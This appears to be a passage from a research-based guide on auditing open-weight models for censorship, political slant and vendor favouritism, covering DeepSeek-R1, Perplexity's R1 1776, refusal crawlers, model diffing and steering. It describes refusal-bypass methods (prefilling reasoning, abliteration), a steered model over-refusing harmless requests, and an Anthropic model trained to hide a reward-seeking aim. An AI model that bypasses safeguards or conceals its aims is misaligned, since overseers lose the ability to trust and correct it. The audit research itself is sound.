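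The comparison uses four sets of answers: two companies' names, each put to two models. With yes-or-no answers and rates near 50%, the number needed in each set is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, as a fraction. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 784 answers in each set, and 5 points takes about 3,136.

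In this invented example, a ministry adapts a model from Vendor A and decides that a 10-point difference would matter. It writes 200 questions about whether to shortlist a software supplier and asks each one four times, giving 800 answers in each set.

| Supplier named in the question | Adapted model says yes | Reference model says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 62% | 57% |
| Rival B | 51% | 52% |
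| Invented company | 48% | 49% |

The adapted model prefers A to B by 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 16 points, but the reference model also prefers A, by 5 points. Subtracting that preference leaves 11 − 5 = 6 points that fame does not explain, with an interval from about −1 to 13. The ministry has therefore neither shown favouritism nor ruled out the 10-point difference it was worried about. It would need about 2,180 answers in each set to detect a difference of 6 points. Both models put B 3 points above the invented company, so the extra 6 points come from better treatment of A, not worse treatment of B.

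These intervals treat all 800 answers as independent, although each question produced four of them. It is safer to calculate the difference for each question and use the spread of those 200 differences. New questions also add more information than repeats of old ones.

Small software errors can hide the effect. Maier and colleagues at first set the output limit too low for the model judging the answers to finish its reasoning, and measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% where the original results implied about 65%. Staff should therefore read a sample of answers themselves. If the answers need a judge, the adapter should remove the company names before scoring.

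Invented scandals make poor test questions because a model may recognise them as false, as Claude's doubts about real stories suggest. Routine purchasing questions are less likely to seem suspicious. The test also detects only favouritism tied to a name. It would miss a model that omits a subject altogether, as DeepSeek's models do with some events in Chinese history.

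## R1 1776: removing Chinese state censorship from DeepSeek-R1

R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity retrained to discuss subjects that China censors. Perplexity released the weights in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released the original. CENIA and AI Singapore adapted models to add languages and regional knowledge, whereas Perplexity wanted to remove a government's influence from another company's model. A name-swap test would not have found that influence, because R1 avoided whole subjects rather than favouring a name.

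### What DeepSeek-R1 would not discuss

China requires providers of AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Part of DeepSeek's censorship is in R1's weights, so it also affects copies that people run on their own machines.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, call this "local censorship", meaning that one developer's model avoids questions that other models answer. They contrast it with refusals common to the whole industry, such as refusing to explain how to make weapons. To collect examples, they took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped questions that any of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept the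 ones R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped that step. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in only 2.7%, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. One stock answer, to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

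The team kept only questions that R1 censored, so the set of 10,030 can't show how often R1 censors. To get a fairer rate, the team generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every answer on 66 topics and more than 90% of the answers on 86. The lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, report much lower figures. They asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics, and on another 72 its answers contained none of the topic's keywords, although its reasoning had mentioned them. Neither happened with 20 harmless comparison topics.

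The two results differ largely because the teams counted different things. A statement that Taiwan is part of China contains the word "Taiwan", so it passes a keyword test while repeating the Chinese government's position. Qiu and colleagues also sent their questions to DeepSeek's own servers, and four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". Their figures therefore mix the effects of the model's weights and DeepSeek's filters, and are not evidence about copies run locally.

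Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. A public service that supplies its model with documents, as GOV.UK Chat does, might therefore encounter less censorship than an open-ended chatbot.

### Whether smaller models inherited it

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training versions of Llama and Qwen on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues asked each one all 10,030 questions and found censorship in only 0.15–0.30% of the answers. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate.

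In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same 70-billion-parameter model, finding that it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and several other sensitive subjects. They had the model write its own requests about each subject and counted unwillingness to write them as a refusal, while Naseh's team used questions from other sources. This difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, but neither team tested the other's questions, so it is unclear how much censorship the smaller models inherited.

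A model can learn censorship from very little training text. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, to which they added censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other China-related topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. An organisation that uses R1 to write training examples for its own model could import the censorship this way, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it.

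### How Perplexity retrained R1

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes most of the method:

1. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that China censors.
2. It built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect censorship in several languages.
3. With the classifier's help, it collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers.
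4. It gathered factual answers to those prompts, complete with reasoning. Perplexity called this one of the hardest parts and did not disclose its exact sources.
5. It post-trained R1 on the prompts and answers.
6. It tested the result on more than 1,000 examples.

In the last step, according to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company also tested the model's mathematics and reasoning, and reports that it did as well as the original DeepSeek-R1.

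The training probably took far less computing than Latam-GPT's. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. If the 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass over them would take 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (80 × 10⁶), or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. CENIA's continued pretraining for Latam-GPT took about 7,000 times as much. The harder requirements were 40,000 good answers and machines with enough memory to train so large a model.

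The retraining replaced some of DeepSeek's choices with those of Perplexity, another vendor. Perplexity decided which topics counted as censored, which answers counted as factual and how to judge the results. The name is also a political statement, since 1776 is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. R1 1776 therefore carries influences from both companies, and the 70-billion-parameter version also carries influences from Meta.

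Perplexity describes the model as unbiased, accurate and factual, but its main test measured whether the model evaded questions or sanitised its answers. A model could answer every question directly and still be wrong or one-sided. The model card also doesn't mention any questions about DeepSeek's or Perplexity's commercial interests. Finke and Casper found that R1 described DeepSeek's scandals more gently than other companies', and training on censored political topics may not have changed that.

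### Fewer refusals, more mistakes

Naseh's team gave R1 1776 the same 10,030 questions through Perplexity's interface and found no censored answers, so by that measure the retraining worked.

The team also got uncensored answers from the original R1 by supplying the opening words of its reasoning. The model then continued the reasoning and gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions, so it evidently still contained much of the information that its censored answers left out. The remaining 215 answers were refusals, most of which came after R1 had reasoned about the question.

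Naseh and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the two approaches on 600 of the questions, using two OpenAI models as judges. One rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%, margins too large to be explained by chance. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the democracy manifesto Charter 08.

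The judges only chose the better answer, so the percentages do not measure how many errors either model made. The judges were also AI models, which may share a blind spot. Still, the result suggests that counting refusals is not enough to judge whether the training succeeded. Training a model to answer every sensitive question may lead it to invent details where it knows little, and an invented biography can do more harm than a refusal.

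A public body can get round the censorship more cheaply with a prompt than by retraining, but this works only when the operator can control the start of the model's reasoning. The operator also has to notice when it fails. Retraining changes the model's default behaviour, which is safer if other organisations will build on the weights.

### Finding refusals nobody thought to test

Perplexity tested topics it had already identified. A fixed list cannot reveal a forbidden topic that its compilers did not know about, and an adapter in another country may not know which topics to include. Rager and colleagues therefore built a crawler, a program that explores a model's refusals much as a search engine explores the web by following links:

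1. It starts from a very general subject and gets the model to list related sensitive terms, by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it.
2. It removes terms that duplicate ones already found.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new term and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the crawler records the term as refused.
4. It picks one of the refused terms at random as the next starting point and repeats the process.

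Another language model then groups the refused terms into topics.

To test whether the crawler finds the topics a model refuses to discuss, the team needed a model with known refusals. It chose Ai2's Tulu 3 8B because Ai2 has published the data used to train the model's refusals, which covers 36 topics. Rager and colleagues report in their abstract that the crawler found 31 topics, but their table of results adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts.

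The crawler was therefore only slightly better on a model without hidden restrictions. It was more useful on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, where direct questions about forbidden topics did not reveal the China-related ones. An adapter could ask the model directly first, then use the crawler if it suspects the model's list is incomplete.

Skipped reasoning is another warning sign. In a sample of 300 responses from DeepSeek's model, half of them refusals, Rager and colleagues found empty reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But about 40% of the responses with empty reasoning were not refusals. Some were short answers to harmless questions, and others were long answers that matched official Chinese positions. Staff could use empty reasoning to decide which answers to read, but not to count censorship automatically.

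The crawler has two main limits. It works only if the user can control the beginning of the model's answer. Anyone can do this with downloaded weights, but most companies' interfaces, including OpenAI's and Google's, did not allow it. Its results also do not show whether the developer trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalised from something else.

### The compressed copy that censored again

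When Rager's team ran the crawler on the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, but the full-precision copy, at 16 bits per weight, refused none of them. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and declined to answer, while the full-precision copy described the protests and the crackdown.

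This kind of compression, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Since an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, the software has to round. In a simple scheme, it takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value *m*, and sets the gap between neighbouring values to

s = m / 127

It then stores each weight *w* as the whole number nearest to *w* / *s*, and multiplies that number by *s* when the model runs. The rounding error is at most *s* / 2.

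Rounding can erase the small changes that fine-tuning makes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.64, so the step size *s* is about 0.005, and Perplexity's training raised another weight from 0.0100 to 0.0112. Both values round to two steps, so the compressed copy stores the same number it would have stored before the training. At 16 bits, the two values remain distinct.

This may be how the censorship returned, but Rager and colleagues did not test the explanation. It is also incomplete. Some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a small change moves them a whole step, so across billions of weights, much of the training's effect should survive. Engineers generally expect compression to 8 bits to do little damage, so the size of the difference is surprising. One model is not enough to show how often compression has this effect.

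Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model during development, but one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that its live public service ran the compressed version, which censored much more. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh's team does not say when it queried the service, but testing after the fix would help explain why it found no censored answers.

An adapter should therefore run its final tests on the exact copy the public will use, with the same software and system prompt, and keep a digital fingerprint of the file so that staff can later confirm which copy they tested. Testing the exact copy matters for SEA-LION, whose Qwen version fits on a laptop only at 4 bits, a much coarser compression than the one that changed R1 1776. Customers who rent a model usually cannot see what precision it runs at, so if the provider compresses it to save money,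 they may find out only when their regression tests give different answers.

### Removing refusals does not remove slant

A model can stop refusing and still repeat a government's position. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this by comparing two open-weight models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with their "abliterated" copies. Outside developers made these copies with an edit that suppresses refusals.

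The test used 22 pairs of statements. Sixteen pairs concerned Taiwan's status, three concerned the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and three were controls about other countries. In each pair about Taiwan, one statement agreed with Taiwan's constitution and how the island is actually governed, and the other gave Beijing's position. The models judged every statement separately, with a yes or a no. The score is the average over the pairs of

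P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A score of +1 means the model always sides with Taiwan, and −1 means it always sides with Beijing. Ko asked every question in English and in Chinese, using both the Traditional characters common in Taiwan and the Simplified ones used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions differed only in their characters.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
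|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, refusals suppressed | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals suppressed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, refusals suppressed, with a corrective system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 open-ended answers about 1989, while the copy edited to suppress refusals never refused. The edited copy also scored higher on Taiwan, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% in Traditional Chinese, 98% in Simplified Chinese and 80% in English. It also used official Chinese names for the 1989 protests, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them to the government. Suppressing refusals did not change everything the model had learned to assert. Other researchers have linked features inside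 Chinese models to state positions.

Bolt comes from an American company and had refused only once in 243 open-ended answers, so the edit had little to remove. Before the edit, though, it agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 91% in Simplified Chinese and 6% in Traditional. Its responses to control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea barely differed between the scripts, so the gap was not simply due to Bolt reading Simplified Chinese poorly.

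Ko suspects that the difference comes from training text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Beijing's political vocabulary appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified-character documents that mentioned Taiwan, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional-character ones. The sample was not either model's training data, so this evidence is only suggestive. But training on such text could lead an American model to adopt Beijing's position without anyone intending it. NVIDIA also discloses that it used some data generated by Chinese companies' models, though Ko found nothing connecting that data to the result.

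The four-sentence corrective prompt in the last row of the table stated, among other things, that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that the model could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. An adapter could add such a prompt at almost no cost. But the prompt contained the answers to the test, and Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well. The prompt also doesn't change the model's weights, so the old answers return wherever someone leaves it out.

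Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and uses Taiwan's constitution as the reference, so the scores measure how close a model is to one side's position, not how neutral it is. The study also covers only two pairs of models, all compressed to about 2 bits per weight. Suppressing refusals also differs from Perplexity's method, which trained R1 on new answers and could therefore change its positions as well as how often it refuses. The study gives a reason to test R1 1776 for slant, but it did not measure that slant itself.

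### How to ask about slant

An adapter that runs such a test can easily misread the answers, because suppressing refusals can also make a model more likely to agree with any claim. In an early trial, Ko asked the edited Bolt a single question in Traditional Chinese, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability of a yes had risen from 42% to 60%, which could be mistaken for a hidden pro-Beijing bias. But the probability of a yes to "Is Taiwan a country?" had also risen, from 22% to 51%. Asking about both sides of each claim and subtracting one probability from the other removes most of this error.

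Wording also affected the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the name its government uses, every model's average score moved towards Taiwan's position. In Simplified Chinese, the original Bolt's agreement that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic fell from 91% to 23%. A test that uses only one name therefore measures the effect of that name along with the model's position.

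Automatic keyword scoring did badly. Ko applied the rules of two existing Taiwan benchmarks, one of them Ko's own, to the models' open-ended answers. Under these rules, 89 of the original Bolt's answers failed, but 64 of those did not assert Beijing's position. Most of these 64 reported that China claims Taiwan, or denied the claim, in words that matched a forbidden phrase. But 206 of the original Qwen's 211 failed answers did assert Beijing's position. An AI assistant judged which answers asserted that position, without a second rater, so the exact counts are less certain than the pattern.

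### Requests that become forbidden when they concern China

Testing a list of topics can also miss refusals that depend on the country in the question. Liu and colleagues tested ten models for this, four from American companies, four from Chinese companies and two smaller open-weight ones. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

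| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Refused, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. It would not help with the same petition in a Chinese city and pointed the user to official channels instead. The American models were also more cautious about China, but much less so than the Chinese models.

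The Chinese companies' models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in censorship on Chinese social media, which targets collective action more than criticism. The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical opinions as not organising anyone.

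These comparisons are strong evidence because each model answered the same request about different places. In the study's broader comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance. The team also counted blocks by the providers' own filters as refusals, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the behaviour comes from the weights an adapter would download. None of the ten models had been through a process like Perplexity's.

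The team repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese companies' models. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the request without refusing it, for example by redirecting the user or giving heavily qualified advice. In English, 2% did so. Counting only refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

Perplexity's judges looked for evasive answers as well as refusals, so they could have caught this behaviour if the test included such requests. A list of censored topics might easily leave them out, since a petition is not a forbidden subject in itself. To find such requests, an adapter would have to set the same practical request in several countries, ask it in every language its service uses, and have fluent speakers check whether the answers help.

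## Comparing Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama from the inside

Model diffing lets researchers compare two models without first guessing where one might be slanted, as they must when they write test questions about petitions or Taiwan. They run the same text through both models, record the activity inside each, and look for anything that only one of them represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to programmers reviewing only the lines of code that changed between two versions. The method requires the weights of both models, so anyone adapting Qwen or Llama can use it on them, but GDS cannot use it on Claude.

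### Activations, features and steering

Each layer of a model turns every token of the text into a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across the whole list that appear with a recognisable subject or behaviour.

In an invented model whose activations have only three numbers, the word "Taipei" might produce (3, 4, 1) and "banana" (4, −3, 2). Suppose researchers have found a feature for Taiwan with the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0). To measure how strongly a word activates it, they multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

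- "Taipei": 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5
- "banana": 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 0

A feature might accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers test this by steering: they add the feature's pattern to the activations while the model writes, or subtract it, and see whether the answers change. Adding twice the pattern to "banana" gives (5.2, −1.4, 2), which raises its Taiwan score from 0 to 2. If the steered model starts bringing up Taiwan when someone asks about fruit, the feature influences what it writes.

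### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can't simply subtract Llama's activations from Qwen's. Activations are lists of numbers, and because the two companies trained their models separately, the first number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the first number in the other's. The models also split text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9".

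A crosscoder deals with the first problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken matched up the two models' tokens and collected 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. Their dictionary had 131,072 features, but the crosscoder could use only about 200 of them to rebuild each pair. Every feature has one pattern for Llama and another for Qwen, so the same feature, such as one for cooking, can look different in each model.

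An ordinary crosscoder tends to overlook differences, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the total error more than one that helps rebuild only one. The researchers therefore divided the dictionary in advance, reserving 5% of the features for Llama, 5% for Qwen and 90% for both. Training minimised

error = |*x*_L − *x̂*_L|² + |*x*_Q − *x̂*_Q|²

Here *x*_L and *x*_Q are the real activations of Llama and Qwen. The crosscoder builds each model's copy, *x̂*_L or *x̂*_Q, from that model's own features and the shared ones. A small extra term, left out here, revives features that have stopped activating.

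They first tried this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The divided dictionary found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive to one model.

A small public body could afford the computing. Collecting the activations took three Nvidia H100 chips about a day, and training each crosscoder took one chip another day. At $4 per chip per hour, the price that seemed plausible for Latam-GPT, collecting the activations and training one crosscoder would cost about $400. Describing the features probably cost much more, since it took about 500,000 queries to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

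### Political features in Qwen and Llama

The researchers found that Qwen3-8B's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission.

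To test the Communist Party feature, they asked 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as the 1989 protests, Xinjiang, press freedom and the origins of the coronavirus. They asked each question at 17 steering strengths, from −4 to +4, where +1 adds the feature at the highest level it had reached naturally. Claude Opus 4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the Chinese government and for coherence. Steering Qwen upwards raised the agreement ratings and steering it downwards lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent. The same test on Llama had almost no effect.

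One question was about the significance of 4 June 1989. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer. Steered at −1.5, it described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian deaths. At +2, it defended the government's actions as a way of keeping society stable. When the researchers steered the model upwards on questions about other countries' controversies, it began to talk about the Communist Party, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

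The ratings mix refusal with slant. The scoring guide gave a smooth refusal 3 out of 5, so a drop from 3 to 1 could simply mean that Qwen had started to answer. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which competes with the companies whose models they examined, and an Anthropic model did the rating. Their published examples let readers check some of the judgements.

A similar test of the American feature used 30 questions about the United States. Steering Llama upwards made its answers more boastful, but steering it downwards had no clear effect. Qwen's answers stayed at the lowest rating throughout.

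The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, which the researchers treat as a replication. The replication is weak because DeepSeek made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Alibaba.

GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. With the feature turned up, the model treated harmless requests as copyright problems and refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it turned down, the model tried to recite protected works but mostly made the words up. The researchers had expected the Chinese political features because of Rager's earlier work, but they had not known about this one, so it is their best evidence that the method can find things nobody thought to test. The feature also serves an ordinary interest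 of the developer, since refusing to reproduce copyrighted text helps protect a company from lawsuits.

Another GPT-OSS feature made the model say that it was ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. If a ministry renames such a model in the system prompt, the feature stays in the weights and might revive the preference for OpenAI's name that Lehr and colleagues measured.

AI Singapore and CENIA adapted larger models from the same families as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so they have a reason to look for these features in SEA-LION and Latam-GPT. The results do not show that either model has them.

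### How many of the exclusive features are real

The political features were a tiny fraction of what the crosscoder set aside as exclusive.

| Features reserved for one model | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Inactive | 624 | 1,375 |
| Active but uninterpretable | 800 | 1,045 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude for closer study | 251 | 351 |
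| Political, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

A feature counted as interpretable if Claude could use a description of the feature to tell, with at least 80% accuracy, which of 20 passages activated it. By that standard, 22% of Qwen's reserved features and 37% of Llama's were inactive or uninterpretable.

There were probably thousands of false positives, though nobody can count them exactly because no list of the true differences exists. Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sex, hacking and similar subjects, and several appeared separately in both models' sets of supposedly exclusive features. Both models refused requests on these subjects in much the same way.

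The researchers also gave features an exclusivity score. They translated a feature's pattern from one model to the other with a separate mathematical mapping, steered both models, and had Claude compare the results, with less similar results scoring higher. All the main political features got the maximum of 5, but so did features for hiking trails, winter weather and dowries. In one published example that also scored 5, a feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". This looks more like a failed translation than a gap in Qwen's knowledge of islands. The score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the steering tests on the political questions are more convincing.

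A feature that is truly exclusive to one model doesn't show that the other model lacks the same information. Llama also contains information about the Chinese government's positions, but the crosscoder found no single matching pattern for them there. The researchers make no claim about whether a company deliberately trained a feature into its model or the model learned it from its data.

The researchers trained the crosscoder three times with different random starting values. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American feature and those for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in only two, so an audit needs more than one run.

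Anyone adapting a model who wants to look for commercial interests would also need to change the flagging instructions, because Claude's list of concerns included censorship, bias and manipulation but not favouring a company's products. A feature for praising Alibaba's shops could have been among the thousands that nobody read. It could also be missing from the dictionary, because the features accounted for only about 82% of the variation in the models' activations.

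### Training a base model to imitate its post-trained version

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that crosscoders can struggle to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a method that suits this comparison better. For Qwen2.5 7B, it worked as follows:

1. They took Alibaba's base model and its post-trained version.
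2. They trained the base model on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts until its activations closely matched those of the post-trained version.
3. They gave both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and measured how far apart their activations still were at the end of each prompt.
4. They ranked the groups by the remaining distance.

In step 2, the base model picks up whatever post-training changed in everyday conversation, such as tone and layout. If the 10,000 prompts contain little or nothing about Tiananmen Square, it has no chance to learn what post-training changed there, and the two models still differ on that subject. For each group, the researchers calculated

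z = (group's average distance − average distance on harmless prompts) / standard deviation on harmless prompts

A group with a z above about 1.6 would be in the top 5%.

For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518. Its z was between 3.6 and 5.0, depending on the distance measure and on whether one uses the paper's main table or its appendix, which disagree. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2, where the Chinese topics fell below the average for harmless prompts. Alibaba's post-training in particular, rather than post-training in general, therefore seems to have changed how Qwen handles these topics. But one control on an older American model is not enough to confirm this.

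They also tested an older DeepSeek model, not R1, and found a much weaker signal. The Chinese topics ranked in the top 5% of groups but not among the top ten, and z was only 0.9 or 1.8, depending on the measure.

Haselhorst and colleagues caution that their comparison cannot establish intent, since a deliberately installed behaviour and a side effect of post-training would look the same. Elsewhere in the appendix, they say they are highly confident that Alibaba trained the behaviour in deliberately. The evidence fits their caution better, because China's rules on AI content make deliberate training plausible but the activations don't show that it happened.

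The test is particularly weak at detecting commercial interests. If the post-trained model behaves unusually on prompts that are common in ordinary chats, the base model learns to imitate that behaviour in step 2, and the difference between the two models disappears. People often ask chatbots what to buy, so the test could miss a general preference for the vendor's products. Anyone adapting a model could reduce the problem by removing shopping questions and company names from the 10,000 prompts, though Haselhorst and colleagues did not try this.

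Their signal for Chinese topics was also much weaker than their signal for behaviours researchers had planted in other models. All the models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. They warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Some training leaves much clearer traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and the model it was made from, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

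The average difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the team translated the difference into words, they got "stocks" and "investments" for the financial model and "culinary" for one of the baking models. Steering with the difference made the models write text that resembled their training examples. An AI investigator with these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details.

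This is probably because every training example concerned the same subject, so a model can lower its errors by always shifting towards that subject, even on unrelated text. When the team removed the shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning text and better on other text.

The traces largely faded when the team mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, because a constant bias towards baking causes errors on that text. Using examples that did not all share a subject also weakened the traces. In some cases, though, the added text made the model learn its intended behaviour less well.

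Anyone adapting a model can use this to check a contractor's work. If a ministry pays a company to fine-tune Llama for benefits advice, its staff can compare the result with the public Llama weights and see whether the difference relates to benefits advice or to something else. Unless Perplexity mixed in other material, the same comparison might show the subject of its changes to R1, since it built its 40,000 prompts around censored topics.

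The technique is less promising for a vendor's own post-training, which covers thousands of subjects. A vendor that wanted to promote its products could spread a few slanted examples among millions of ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may be a poor guide to broader training.

### What an adapter can compare

An adapter with downloaded weights has three useful comparisons, and each one hides whatever the two models have in common.

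| Comparison | What a difference can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's base model with its post-trained model | Changes from the vendor's post-training | Anything already in the base |
| One vendor's model with another's | Political or commercial habits that only one has | Anything both have |
| Starting model with the adapted model | Changes from the adapter's or a contractor's training | Anything the training left alone |

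The first comparison requires the vendor's base model. If the vendor has not released it, the adapter can start from another company's base model, but the signal is likely to be weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this by training Llama to imitate a Qwen model in which they had planted two behaviours. Both behaviours still stood out, but their z scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

Simple subtraction shows why the base model is a blind spot. Suppose pretraining contributes an amount *v* to an activation and post-training adds *p*. The base model has *v*, the post-trained model has *v* + *p*, and the difference is

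(*v* + *p*) − *v* = *p*

Comparing the base with the post-trained version removes the part of *v* that came from the vendor's choice of pretraining text. If a model learned Beijing's terms for Taiwan from mainland Chinese web pages during pretraining, as Ko suspects NVIDIA's Bolt did, the comparison might show nothing. It would also miss any influence that Latam-GPT inherited from Meta, because CENIA started from Llama's base.

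Comparing two vendors' models can similarly miss a preference they share. Llama and Qwen may both favour famous American brands because both learned from an English-language web full of them, and a crosscoder would put that preference among the shared features. Adding a third model helps only if it lacks the preference. To find an interest that every available model shares, the organisation adapting the model has to judge answers against its own standard, for example by checking whether the assistant recommends the supplier with the better offer.

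## Audits of models with deliberately planted aims

If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or the auditors may have missed it. To measure how often auditors miss hidden aims, researchers train a test model to pursue an aim they have chosen, then ask auditors who haven't been told the aim to find it. The share of attempts that succeed is the audit's detection rate. Researchers can't calculate this rate from companies' own models, because an aim that every auditor missed would never be counted.

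### Four teams and one hidden aim

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of a blind audit of this kind. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high marks from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when people would have preferred something else. They also taught it that reward models had 52 biases, all invented, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The model hid its aim when asked about it.

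Four teams of researchers investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the planted aim. The fourth had only black-box access, much like a customer renting a model, and did not find the aim despite extensive efforts.

Researchers successfully used the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user sometimes revealed the aim, because the model concealed it only when writing as the assistant. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which build a dictionary of features for one model, much as a crosscoder does for two. Some features related to the aim became active even on harmless questions.

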